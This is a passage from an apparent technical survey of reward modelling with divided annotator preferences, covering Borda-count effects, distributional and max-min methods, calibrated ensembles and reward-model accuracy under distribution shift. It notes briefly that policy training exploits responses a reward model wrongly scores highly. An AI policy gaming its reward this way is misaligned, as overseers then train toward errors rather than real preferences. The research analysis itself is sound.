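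When 60% of annotators prefer a to b, b's fitted score is still about 0.3 points higher, which implies that 58% prefer b, although only 40% do. The higher-scoring response changes at p = 2/3, so in a pool of 100 people, replacing one annotator can change which response the policy learns to give.

Choosing b is defensible because nobody ranks it last, whereas 40% rank a last. The survey notes that the Borda count tends to favour broadly acceptable responses, though critics complain that this rewards blandness. But the result also depends on how many near-identical responses are among the candidates, which has little to do with what people want. If there are k near-identical versions of c, then a wins only if its share exceeds (k + 1)/(k + 2). This threshold is 67% with one version and 91% with nine. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so how responses are sampled can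 change the ranking. The survey describes a remedy that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, but a developer then has to define similarity.

Many developers reduce several votes on a pair to the majority's choice before training, which can also change the result. Here, 60% of annotators prefer response a to each of the others, so a would now get the highest score. Annotators can also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% claimed to rank the responses a, c, b, the totals for a, b and c would become 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0, and their favourite, a, would win.

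Averaging can still work in some cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that training ranks responses by their average value if judgments vary around that average only through independent random noise, with the same well-behaved distribution for every response. When people's values differ, no method can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone. Suppose half the annotators would gain 3 points from a response and half would lose 1, so the average effect is +1. If instead half would gain 1 and half would lose 3, the average effect is −1, but the vote is 50–50 in both cases.

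Real reward models also can't score each response independently, because all the scores depend on shared parameters. The survey describes a theorem about models that compute a weighted sum of fixed features. Such a model can rank one response below another even when every annotator prefers the first, which the Borda count would never do.

### Learning a spread of scores

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, distributional preference learning, trains the reward model to output a range of possible scores for each response. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the probability of preferring a to b is

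P(a ≻ b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In another version, it assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. Both versions train on ordinary comparisons, without knowing who made them. They can learn the spread because a divisive response has an unusual record, losing fairly often to weak responses and beating strong ones fairly often.

The team tested the method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, using reward models built on Llama 2 7B. On the original data, models trained on both kinds of comparison recognised the type of prompt and applied the matching standard, as Bai and colleagues had suspected. The team then had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard, so that the two standards conflicted and the prompt no longer indicated which one applied.

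They then scored 187 pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into giving harmful help. The cautious versions in the table use the 1st percentile of a response's predicted score distribution, meaning the score that only 1% of the distribution lies below.

| Reward model | Scored the harmful response higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
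| Helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, ordinary training | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, mean and deviation, using the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Both, mean and deviation, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both, ten score levels, using the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, ten score levels, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The method also detected the conflict. In the mean-and-deviation version, differences between the responses' means accounted for 89% of the variance in scores on helpfulness data and 77% on harmlessness data, but only 53% on the mixture. A developer could use this figure to notice that a dataset combines different standards, even if nobody recorded them.

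The cautious score accounts for disagreement among annotators, but gives those who score a response low something close to a veto. That worked here because the responses they disagreed about were the harmful ones. If the low scores came from people who dislike refusals, the same rule would penalize refusing. The distribution doesn't show which people gave the low scores.

### Why comparisons don't fix the spread

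Another problem with the mean-and-deviation version is that comparisons cannot determine the size of the variance or the overall level of the means, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. Suppose two responses have means of 2 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 1. The formula gives a 92% preference for the first. Doubling every mean and deviation doubles both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so the preference is still 92%. Because each comparison involves only one prompt, the means and deviations could even be multiplied by a different number for each prompt without changing the preferences. A standard deviation of 2 on one prompt therefore doesn't necessarily mean more disagreement than a standard deviation of 1 on another.

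Their solution adds two yes-or-no labels for individual responses, which show whether a response exceeds a low quality threshold τ₁ and a high one τ₂. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of a yes, and z₁ and z₂ are the corresponding points on the standard normal distribution, then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + s · z₁

With thresholds of −1 and 1, suppose 84% of judgments put a response above the low threshold and 50% put it above the high one. Then z₁ is about 1 and z₂ is 0, so the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 2. If 98% put it above the low threshold instead, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation falls to about 1. The thresholds are the same for every prompt, so these labels also determine the prompt offset.

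Fang and colleagues report that their method produced better reward models and policies than the alternatives on four datasets with divided votes. However, they generated the threshold labels from the scores of other reward models or of language models acting as judges. A single score per response doesn't record disagreement between people, so the scale of the variance may reflect how hard those scores are to predict. Labels from several people would be closer to what the theory assumes. Even then, a mean and a variance can't distinguish two opposed camps from a population with a smooth range of opinion.

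### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, learn a separate reward model for each group of annotators. Their method needs to know which comparisons came from the same person, but it works out the groups itself:

1. Choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. For each annotator, calculate how probable each model makes that person's recorded choices, and assign the person to the model that makes them most probable.
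3. Retrain each model on the comparisons from the people assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups settle.

The policy then trains in rounds. In each round, the developer estimates the average reward that each group gets from the current policy, finds the group with the lowest, and updates the policy to raise that group's reward, subject to the usual KL penalty. The aim is to maximise

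min_u E[r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r_u is the reward model for group u. A worst-case ensemble takes the lowest score for each response separately. Here the minimum applies to each group's average reward, so the policy can satisfy one group with some responses and another group with others.

In the example with three responses, suppose both groups value their favourite at 1, their second choice at 0.5 and their last choice at 0. Without a KL penalty, the best policy gives response a one third of the time and response b two thirds, and each group gets an average of 2/3. Group size doesn't affect this result, even if one group contains 99% of annotators. The result does depend on the scale of each group's scores, as the minimum of an ensemble does.

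The team's experiments show that a single reward model can predict a minority's preferences poorly. The team used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different preferences. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted the first group's choices 66.8% of the time and the second's 70.4%. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, the figures were 71.6% and 42.0%, so the model did worse than chance for the minority.

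They then trained policies from Tulu 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, and had GPT-4 compare each policy's responses with the original model's according to each group's preferences. In one of the three pairs of groups, the policy trained on the lopsided data won 55.1% of comparisons by the majority's standard and 45.1% by the minority's. The max-min policy won 57.5% and 60.0%. A policy trained with a single reward model on equal amounts of data from both groups won 56.0% and 52.0%, so a more balanced dataset would have achieved part of the gain.

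The test used only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The method had placed every simulated user in the right group by the fourth iteration, but the users were easy to sort because there were only two groups, of equal size, and the team had set the number of groups in advance. Real annotators may not form such clear groups, and a small minority would be harder to find.

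### A small ensemble that votes like the annotators

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2025) trains several reward models and gives each a weight, with the weights summing to one. It does this without using annotator groups or names. If 70% of annotators prefer one response to another, models with a total weight of 70% should score that response higher. An ensemble that achieves this for every pair is pairwise calibrated. Its error is the average squared difference between the share of annotators who prefer a response and the total weight of the models that score it higher.

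A small ensemble can closely match the share of the population that prefers a response. If that share is p and the ensemble gives equal weight to the reward functions of k randomly drawn annotators, its expected squared error is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 functions, the typical gap is at most ten percentage points. But developers can't observe people's reward functions directly, and the team proves that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt.

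Their practical method builds the ensemble one model at a time:

1. Train a reward model to match the fraction of votes for each response, instead of the majority's choice.
2. For each pair, subtract the ensemble's current share from the annotators' share.
3. Train a new model to predict what remains.
4. Reset all the weights to minimise the squared error, and repeat from step 2.

On four datasets, ensembles of two to four models often had a lower error than any single model that assigns its whole vote to one response in each pair. Gains tapered off at about six models. Such a single model is a weak baseline because its squared error on a 60–40 split is at least 0.16, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry model that predicts 60% has an error of zero. The case for the ensemble is that each of its models can train a distinct policy, whereas a Bradley–Terry model expresses the same split as a small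 difference in score. The models did rank responses differently on MultiPref, a dataset with about four human judgments per pair, where the rank correlations between models ranged from −0.33 to 0.69.

The models can match the votes without matching real people. Suppose half the annotators rank three responses a, b, c and half rank them c, b, a. Every pair splits 50–50. The same happens if half rank them a, c, b and half rank them b, c, a, but b is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of half the people in the second. A perfectly calibrated ensemble could therefore represent opinions that no annotator holds.

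The team also worried that some models in an ensemble might represent extreme views. They prove that a developer can remove models that disagree with the population unusually often while losing only a limited amount of calibration. This guarantee is weak when opinion is very divided. On MultiPref, only 63% of annotators on average chose the majority's answer, so any single reward function must disagree with at least 37% of judgments. At that level, the theorem allows models it classes as outliers to hold more than half of the ensemble's weight.

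### One response still has to be chosen

A critic can object that this only postpones the decision, since a user usually gets one answer. Halpern and colleagues suggest three ways to use an ensemble of policies. The system can show several answers or merge them into a consensus statement, pick the policy that best fits the user's stated preferences, or choose a policy at random with probability proportional to its weight. Picking a policy by the user's preferences answers the objection most directly, because different users can then get different responses. It doesn't help when the system knows nothing about the user, or when the response affects other people.

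Voting theory offers another option, the maximal lottery. This is a probability distribution over responses such that annotators prefer a response drawn from it to one drawn from any other distribution at least half the time on average. If majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a by equal margins, the lottery gives each response a probability of one third. Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy towards this distribution by having it compete against other policies, using a model of pairwise preferences to score each comparison.

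The methods give different results for the same 60–40 split between annotators who rank the responses a, b, c and those who rank them b, c, a. The table ignores the KL penalty.

| Method | Responses given |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry training on all votes | Always b |
| Bradley–Terry training on majority choices | Always a |
| Maximal lottery | Always a |
| Max-min, with values of 1, 0.5 and 0 | a one third of the time, b two thirds |
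| Random choice from a calibrated ensemble | a 60% of the time, b 40% |

The lottery gives the minority nothing here, and would do the same with a 51–49 split, but it does have a guarantee about average reward. The survey by Halpern and colleagues considers annotators whose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with a parameter η that is larger when they choose more consistently. For large η, the best possible average reward is at most about η/2 times what the lottery achieves, and no rule can guarantee a smaller ratio from one anonymous comparison per annotator. The Borda winner's worst-case ratio is at least about η.

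A developer who cares about the average therefore has a reason to use the lottery, and one who cares about the worst-off group has a reason to use max-min. One can reply to the critic that combining preferences always requires some rule, and a developer who doesn't pick one usually gets the Borda count. But representing disagreement in the reward doesn't ensure variety in the output. As *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out, methods designed for diverse preferences can still reduce several acceptable answers to one target.

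### Deciding who counts as a group

Max-min training also depends on how the developer divides people into groups. Splitting a group into two halves that agree changes nothing, but separating out a few people with unusual tastes can give them decisive influence over the policy. Developers can group people by demographic category, but people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. Very small groups also provide too little data to train a reward model.

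Developers who already have several reward models might treat each annotator pool as a group, even though its members may not share one view. In MultiPref, two screened experts judged each pair, and according to *Whose Gold?* (2026), they disagreed 50.1% of the time. A reward model trained on the expert pool would average over that disagreement too.

Distributional preference learning and calibrated ensembles avoid defining groups, but they give less information about whom each score represents. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) notes that some methods need annotators' identities, while others produce a set of possible rewards without a direct way to personalise the policy for a new user. Asking each annotator for a little more information would help, since the survey reports that, under some assumptions about how rewards depend on a response's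 features, the distribution of opinions can be learned from two comparisons per annotator but not from one.

### Telling a minority view from a mistake

A developer who protects every minority of annotators will sometimes protect people who misread the question. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish these people from a minority with a different preference. The same 50–50 vote could come from two groups with firm, opposing preferences, from people who answer differently each time, or from people who have no preference but have to pick something.

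Asking the same people again helps to separate these cases. Let D_diff be the probability that two different annotators disagree about a pair, and D_same the probability that one annotator gives different answers on two occasions. Then

D_diff − D_same = τ/2

where τ measures lasting disagreement between people. With a 50–50 vote, D_diff is 0.5. If people also contradict themselves half the time, τ is 0 and the disagreement is noise. If they never contradict themselves, τ is 1 and there are two fixed camps. Offering a "no preference" option shows how many people were only guessing. A developer needs this extra data only for a sample of comparisons. The formula assumes that repeated answers are independent once the annotator's views are fixed, so people who remember their first answer would make the disagreement look more lasting than it is.

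Inconsistent answers can change the overall verdict. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent answers were skewed in one direction, so collecting more of them would not have averaged out the error.

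Other evidence suggests that much disagreement is sincere. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), annotators labelled posts as hateful or merely offensive and highlighted the words that led to their decision. Pairs who chose different labels shared 59% of their highlighted words on average, compared with 57% for pairs who chose the same label, so those who disagreed seem to have noticed the same things but judged them differently. Developers can also try to remove errors without removing minority views. *NUTMEG* (2025) estimates a separate correct label for each subgroup while filtering out careless annotations, although it requires knowing which subgroup each annotator belongs to.

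Consistency tests don't detect when annotators consistently interpret the same instruction differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both would pass the test, even though clearer instructions might remove their disagreement. Similarly, in the example of the feverish toddler, the two reward models could rank the answers in opposite orders because their annotators got different instructions, even if both groups would agree on what to tell the parent.

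## How accurate reward models remain on unfamiliar prompts and responses

Combining separate reward models nearly always means using at least one of them to score prompts or responses unlike its training data. Even Meta's switch needs a safety score for every ordinary prompt. Whether this does much harm depends on how accurate the models remain on unfamiliar data.

### Three kinds of shift

A preference dataset depends on which prompts people send, which responses they see, and the standard they use to judge those responses. Each of these can change while the other two stay the same. The prompts change when a reward model trained on summaries of Reddit posts has to score summaries of news articles. The responses change when a different language model writes them, or when the policy changes during reinforcement learning. The standard changes when the people judging the responses want something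 different than before.

When new annotators apply a different standard, a reward model can disagree with them even if it predicts its original annotators' judgments perfectly. New prompts or responses pose a different problem because the model can mispredict even its original annotators' judgments.

Most tests report accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. The definition in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) counts a tie as half right, so a model that gives every response the same score gets 50%. An accuracy near 50% means the model's ranking is almost useless for predicting which response people prefer. An accuracy of 20% means the model usually ranks the two responses in the wrong order, so reversing its rankings would give an accuracy of 80%.

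### Why a backwards model does more harm than a random one

An invented example shows how these two failures affect a sum. Suppose model H is on familiar ground. Its lead for the better response averages one point and varies around that with a standard deviation of one, following a normal distribution, so H is right 84% of the time. Model S is off-distribution. Its lead averages m points, with the same standard deviation and independent errors. The lead in the summed score then averages 1 + m, with a standard deviation of √2, and

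accuracy of the sum = Φ((1 + m) / √2)

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution.

| Average lead from S (m) | Accuracy of S alone | Accuracy of H + S |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 86% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 81% |
| 0 | 50% | 76% |
| −0.5 | 31% | 64% |
| −1 | 16% | 50% |

Adding a random model to H adds noise, which lowers accuracy by eight percentage points. A model that is right 31% of the time adds the same noise and also cancels half of H's average lead. The difference grows as more models are added. Adding four random models to H leaves the sum right 67% of the time, but adding four that are each right 31% of the time lowers that to 33%, which is worse than chance.

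In the second row, adding a model at full weight makes the result worse even though the model is right 60% of the time, which is better than chance. In this example, S must be right about 66% of the time for an equal-weight sum to beat H alone. At a small enough weight, any model above chance helps. The best weight for a random model is zero, and a backwards model would need a negative weight, which a developer would choose only if they knew it was backwards.

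### Early tests across datasets

In 2023, Zeng and colleagues trained five separate reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, conversations from the volunteer project OpenAssistant, answers written with the help of web search, and summaries. They tested each model on the other sources and found that training on one source could reduce accuracy on the rest.

They also looked at the margin by which each model scored the preferred response above the other one on the harmlessness comparisons. Compared with an untrained model's margins, the harmlessness model's had shifted in one direction and the other four models' had shifted in the opposite direction. The margins of those four had similarly shaped distributions but quite different averages and spreads, so the models would not have had equal weight in a sum of their scores.

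The plain average of the five 13-billion-parameter models was right on only 46.0% of the summary comparisons, although the summary model alone was right on 71.2%. If the other four models had scored summaries at random, they could have pulled the average towards 50% but not below it, so they probably tended to favour the wrong summary. With the 7-billion-parameter versions, trained on the same data, the average was right 63.6% of the time. Behaviour on unfamiliar data can evidently differ a great deal between two models of the same family.

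Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, ran a larger test that also compared two kinds of reward model. An explicit reward model is the ordinary kind. An implicit one comes from a policy trained by direct preference optimization. Rearranging the exact solution to the KL-penalised problem turns that policy into a reward model, apart from a prompt offset:

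r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Implicit reward models are convenient because a developer who already has such a policy gets one for free.

The team trained explicit and implicit reward models on each of three datasets, starting from each of three language models, and tested them on five other datasets. Averaged over the nine combinations, the explicit models were right 76.6% of the time on familiar data and the implicit ones 76.7%. On the other datasets, the explicit models were right 66.3% of the time and the implicit ones 63.5%. The explicit model was more accurate in about half the experiments on familiar data and in more than 90% of those on unfamiliar data.

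Lin and colleagues also tested two of the shifts separately. For new prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles judged by the same annotators. For new responses, they kept the prompts and had Llama 3 8B write the answers. The implicit model did worse in both tests. They also used each reward model to label new responses for two further rounds of policy training. The policy trained with the explicit model then beat GPT-4 in 13.9% of comparisons, and the one trained with the implicit model did so in 11.1%.

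For combining reward models, the ten points of accuracy that even explicit models lost matter more than the three-point gap between the two kinds of model. Some of that loss may only reflect harder test sets, but models trained on different data also do worse when the test set is fixed. A small explicit model trained on Anthropic's comparisons was right on 70.4% of Anthropic's test comparisons. One trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of GPT-4's judgments, was right on 58.0% of them, and one trained on the public's votes at Arena was right on 54.2%.

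On the safety part of RewardBench, the model trained on Anthropic's data was right 74.1% of the time. The one trained on UltraFeedback was close to random, at 52.4%, and the one trained on Arena votes was wrong more often than right, at 37.7%. Adding the Arena model's scores to a safety model's could therefore lower accuracy more than adding random numbers of the same size.

### Responses matter more than prompts

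*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) tested an OpenAssistant reward model against human judgments of English summaries, after machine-translating the prompts (the texts to be summarised), the responses (the summaries), or both. The table averages the results for French, Spanish and German.

| Translated | Accuracy | Calibration error |
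|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.3% | 0.145 |
| Prompts only | 70.3% | 0.108 |
| Responses only | 65.7% | 0.200 |
| Both | 64.4% | 0.198 |

Reward models lose over three times as much accuracy on unfamiliar responses as on unfamiliar prompts. Translation errors may explain part of this, since a clumsy translation can make it harder to tell a good summary from a bad one.

To vary the size of the shift, the team inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. When they corrupted the responses slightly, the model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence, so it became overconfident. When they corrupted the responses heavily, its confidence also fell sharply, and it was better calibrated than on the original text. Good calibration doesn't make the scores useful, though, because a model can be perfectly calibrated by giving everything a 50% chance. The original human labels may also be meaningless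 once the summaries are gibberish. The practical danger is with slightly unfamiliar responses, where the scores are less accurate but look just as decisive.

Corrupting the prompts had surprisingly little effect, even when they were completely random. This suggests that the model scored the summaries largely without using the text they summarised, rather than that it was robust to unfamiliar prompts. Such a model would be reliable only where a good response can be recognised without the prompt. The experiment used one small model on one task, so later models may rely on the prompt more.

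### Models that learned the wrong lesson

A reward model can transfer well for the wrong reason. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, built 69 pairs of training and test sets and fine-tuned reward models from LLaMA-30B. In many pairs, the test set differed from the training set only in subject or format, and the models often transferred very well. A model trained on Python problems was right on 84% of comparisons about American history.

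Other pairs tested what the models had learned. In ordinary training data, the response that follows the instruction is usually also helpful, accurate and similar to text on the internet. The team wrote test comparisons in which these features do not all appear in the same response. The last column shows accuracy after training on data for the test task itself.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | With training for the test |
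|---|---|---|---|
| American history | Instructions to be unhelpful | 12.4% | 100% |
| Pattern puzzles | Trick questions that tempt people into an error | 13.2% | 100% |
| Mathematics | Instructions that offer a reward for disobeying | 45.6% | 91.9% |
| Python code | Questions about common misconceptions | 58.8% | 93.9% |

The last column shows that the models could make these judgments. The original training data did not determine which feature to reward, and the models learned the wrong one.

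The top row also shows that accuracy can fall far below chance even when the standard of judgment stays the same. In both training and testing, the right response is the one that follows the instruction. Only the prompts changed, and a shortcut that raised accuracy in training lowered it in testing. So if a component usually ranks the wrong response higher on new data, a developer can't conclude from this that its annotators wanted something different.

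Clymer and colleagues collected 15 of the hardest shifts into the GENIES benchmark and tried seven ways of adapting a model. The best was mass mean shift, which averages the model's internal activations for good responses and for bad ones, then takes the difference between the two averages as a direction. It ranks new responses by how well their activations line up with that direction. This method was still near random or worse on 6 of the 15 shifts. The team chose shifts on which ordinary fine-tuning did badly, so this result doesn't estimate how often reward models fail in practice. But training a policy against a reward model also favors responses that the reward model wrongly scores highly, so the reward model has to be accurate in the worst case as well as on average.

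High accuracy on familiar data did not guarantee good generalization. Ordinary fine-tuning was right 94% of the time when training and test data matched, compared with 86% for mass mean shift, but mass mean shift did better when the benchmark shifted the data.

### Datasets with a shared goal in 2026

The experiments so far used models from 2024 or earlier. In a more recent study, *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on each of three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets. They then tested every model on the other two datasets with the same goal. The table shows results for the models built on Llama 3.1.

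| Test set | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpfulness | 72.6% | 61.0% (HelpSteer3), 64.7% (UltraFeedback) |
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 67.8% (Anthropic), 71.3% (UltraFeedback) |
| UltraFeedback | 77.3% | 71.5% (Anthropic), 73.5% (HelpSteer3) |
| Anthropic harmlessness | 72.5% | 64.9% (PKU-SafeRLHF), 70.2% (RAIL) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 89.3% | 92.6% (Anthropic), 96.5% (RAIL) |
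| RAIL | 91.1% | 81.2% (PKU-SafeRLHF), 90.2% (Anthropic) |

When a second set of models, built on Qwen3, is included, accuracy was an average of 5.2 points lower for models trained on a different dataset from the one they were tested on. The average drop was 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. PKU-SafeRLHF lowers the harmlessness average because models trained on other data did better on it than the model trained on that dataset. Without that test set, the average drop for harmlessness is 5.9 points.

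The lowest of these accuracies was 58.4%, for a Qwen3 model trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic's helpfulness data, which is still clearly above the 50% expected by chance. Bai and colleagues found a much worse failure when they tested harmlessness models on helpfulness. Reward models seem to keep preferring the better response more often than not when the training and test data share a goal. Even so, several of these accuracies are below the 66% that a second model needed in the invented example for an equal-weight sum to be worth using.

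The paper's main subject is weak-to-strong training, in which a small reward model labels data for a larger one. This costs less than one might expect. Off-distribution, the weak labels lowered accuracy by another 1.2 points on average, compared with the 5.2 points lost even with the original labels. To reduce the loss, the team added a penalty to the training objective:

L = L_pref + λ · D

where L_pref is the usual preference loss, computed on the small model's labels, and D is the average squared distance between the model's internal representation of the responses and that of a frozen copy from before training. The idea is that fine-tuning on one dataset overwrites general features that would have helped on others.

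The penalty cut the extra loss from weak labels to 0.2 points, but it did not help in every case. When models trained on HelpSteer3 were tested on Anthropic's helpfulness data, the penalty raised the Llama model's accuracy from 54.4% to 61.2% but lowered the Qwen model's from 59.4% to 56.8%. The penalty also improved transfer when reward models had to pick the best of four UltraFeedback responses. A Llama model trained on weak HelpSteer3 labels picked the best response 45.2% of the time without the penalty and 48.9% with it, compared with 55.5% for a model trained with the penalty on UltraFeedback itself and 25% for random choice.

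Le and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets differ in prompts, response styles and annotation all at once. For example, the preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic's helpfulness data, and GPT-4 supplied the judgments in UltraFeedback. These results therefore don't show how much of the lost accuracy comes from each difference.

A similar loss appears in reasoning tasks. *MASPRM* (2025) trained process reward models, which score the steps of a solution as well as the final answer, and used them to guide a search for solutions. When the reward models were trained on a related dataset instead of the matching one, accuracy was 5.8 points lower, but still 7.6 points higher than when the search used the language model's own probabilities instead of a reward model.

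### Reward models that write out a judgment

Some newer reward models, called generative reward models, write an assessment of the response before scoring it, as the judge in *DeepSeek-V4* does. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey of reward models for reasoning, that many reward models still do poorly on data unlike their training data, especially the ordinary kind that only outputs a number. Accuracy can fall when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes. They expect generative reward models to handle these changes better.

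The survey supports this with two studies that built both kinds from the same language model and used them to choose among sampled solutions. On unfamiliar tasks, the generative models led to more correct answers each time, for example 73% against 64% in physics. But their average advantage, calculated from the survey's figures, was 5.4 points on unfamiliar tasks and 4.7 on familiar ones, so they were more accurate in general, with little sign of being especially robust. They are also slower and more expensive to run.

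Training a generative model on several subjects can even make it worse on others. *RM-OPD* (2026) compares training one model on three subjects by reinforcement learning with training a specialist for each subject and then teaching one model to imitate the relevant specialist. Neither approach reliably transferred better. On ordinary chat, which was not one of the three subjects, accuracy was 59.4% before this training, 58.1% after joint training and 61.0% after imitating the specialists. On pairs of creative-writing responses, joint training did better, at 67.7% against 65.0% for imitation.

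### What predicts good transfer

In the GENIES experiments, the best single predictor of a fine-tuned reward model's accuracy was the language model's accuracy at ranking responses before fine-tuning. This ranking compares two responses by the probability the model assigns to their text. Across the 69 shifts, its accuracy had a correlation of 0.7 with the accuracy of the fine-tuned reward model. The fine-tuned models agreed with this ranking on 70% of test comparisons and with the correct answer on only 66%. Given a few comparisons with trusted labels, a developer can measure the ranking's accuracy on a new kind of prompt without training anything.

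Smaller models' accuracy across the shifts also helped predict LLaMA-30B's. The correlation was 0.74 for a model with 3 billion parameters and 0.95 for one with 13 billion. A team could therefore test a planned combination on smaller models before training the full-sized versions, although the predictions may be less reliable when the models differ greatly in size.

Model size is a less reliable predictor of accuracy on unfamiliar data. Larger models did better when only the subject or format changed, but on average they did no better on tests designed to expose shortcuts. Newer results are also mixed. When models trained on HelpSteer3 were tested on Anthropic's helpfulness data, accuracy rose from 53.0% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 61.0% for one with 8 billion, but fell from 59.4% for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion to 58.4% for one with 8 billion.

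A few training examples from an unfamiliar task can make a large difference. In some GENIES tests, replacing 6 of 650 training comparisons with examples from the target task completely changed the result. But a model that had learned to prefer short responses kept doing so even when 10% of its training data favoured long ones. Meta's safety reward model for Llama 2, which was trained on a little helpfulness data, stayed above chance at judging helpfulness.

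It is unclear why the crude ranking predicts transfer so well. Ability alone doesn't explain it, because accuracy after training for the test task had almost no correlation with transfer. Clymer and colleagues suspected that reward models learn "probable text is good" as a shortcut. If so, the models should follow the shortcut most closely when it worked well in training, but the correlation was only 0.2. The link between the ranking and transfer should also have reversed when the team trained on data where probable text was usually worse, but it disappeared.

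No one has a good explanation for why reward models often transfer better in one direction than the other. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, the small model trained on UltraFeedback scored about 74% on Arena's votes, as well as the model trained on those votes. On UltraFeedback's test set, the Arena model trailed the UltraFeedback model by more than 11 points. The RAIL model beat the PKU-SafeRLHF model by 7 points on PKU-SafeRLHF's own test set, despite being trained on a dataset less than a third of the size. To learn how a component will perform on another component's prompts, a developer still has to collect some judgments on those prompts and test it.

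## Whether reward models differ because of their annotators or their prompts

Preference datasets usually differ in their annotators, instructions, prompts and responses all at once, so a disagreement between reward models trained on them could come from any of the four. Statisticians call this confounding. More data of the same kind doesn't show which difference is responsible, because all four still change together.

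Developers need to know why reward models disagree so they can tell whether to correct a mistake or choose between different values. In the example of the feverish toddler, the safety model scores the refusal 4.5 points above the correct dose. If the model were calibrated on this question, 99% of the specialists would choose the refusal, which the developer could check by asking them. If most specialists choose the correct dose, the safety model has mispredicted its own annotators and needs training data about medicines. If nearly all choose the refusal, the developer should check that the instructions given to the specialists didn't cause the choice, and then decide how much the specialists' view should count.

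### What a crossed design would show

Suppose crowdworkers judged everyday prompts and specialists judged risky ones, each time choosing between a cautious response and a direct one. The crowdworkers chose the cautious response 20% of the time and the specialists 80%. The table gives three invented sets of preferences that fit these figures equally well. The developer has data for only the first two columns.

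| What matters | Crowdworkers, everyday prompts | Specialists, risky prompts | Crowdworkers, risky prompts | Specialists, everyday prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the prompts | 20% | 80% | 70% | 30% |
| Mostly the annotators | 20% | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| The combination | 20% | 80% | 20% | 20% |

In the first row, changing the prompts moves the figure by 50 points and changing the annotators moves it by 10. In the second row, the two effects are reversed. In the third, the two groups of annotators agree completely on everyday prompts but differ by 60 points on risky ones, so no single number describes the effect of the annotators.

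A crossed design collects the missing judgments by having both groups judge both sets of prompts, with the same responses and the same instructions. To also measure the effect of the instructions, the developer needs each group to work under both versions, which doubles the combinations of group and prompt set from four to eight combinations of group, prompt set and instructions.

These judgments show what people want. To find out where the reward models go wrong, the developer can train one model on each combination of annotator group and prompt type, then test it on the others. If a model trained on crowdworkers' everyday judgments fails on their risky judgments, the failure comes from the unfamiliar text, since the annotators are the same. If models trained on the two groups' judgments of the same comparisons disagree more than two models trained on one group's judgments would, the likely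 cause is a difference between the groups.

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) sets out conditions under which a developer can learn a group's preferences from preference data. Within a group, the items a person judges must be unrelated to what that person would prefer. Every group must also have some chance of judging every kind of item, a condition called overlap. Assigning items at random satisfies both conditions without requiring anyone to judge every item. Letting users write their own prompts can violate both. For example, medical experts ask more specialised questions than other users and may also prefer more technical answers.

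They tested the effect of overlap on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, using the opposite-standard labels that Siththaranjan and colleagues had added. Each reward model's input included the standard to apply. They varied how often the standard matched the type of prompt in the training data, from always (no overlap) to half the time (fully random). The table shows results for their best method, which discourages the model from using the type of prompt as a stand-in for the standard.

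| Training comparisons with matching prompt and standard | Accuracy on matching pairs | Accuracy on mismatched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 68.4% | 53.5% |
| 90% | 68.4% | 58.9% |
| 80% | 67.9% | 61.3% |
| 50% | 66.3% | 63.7% |

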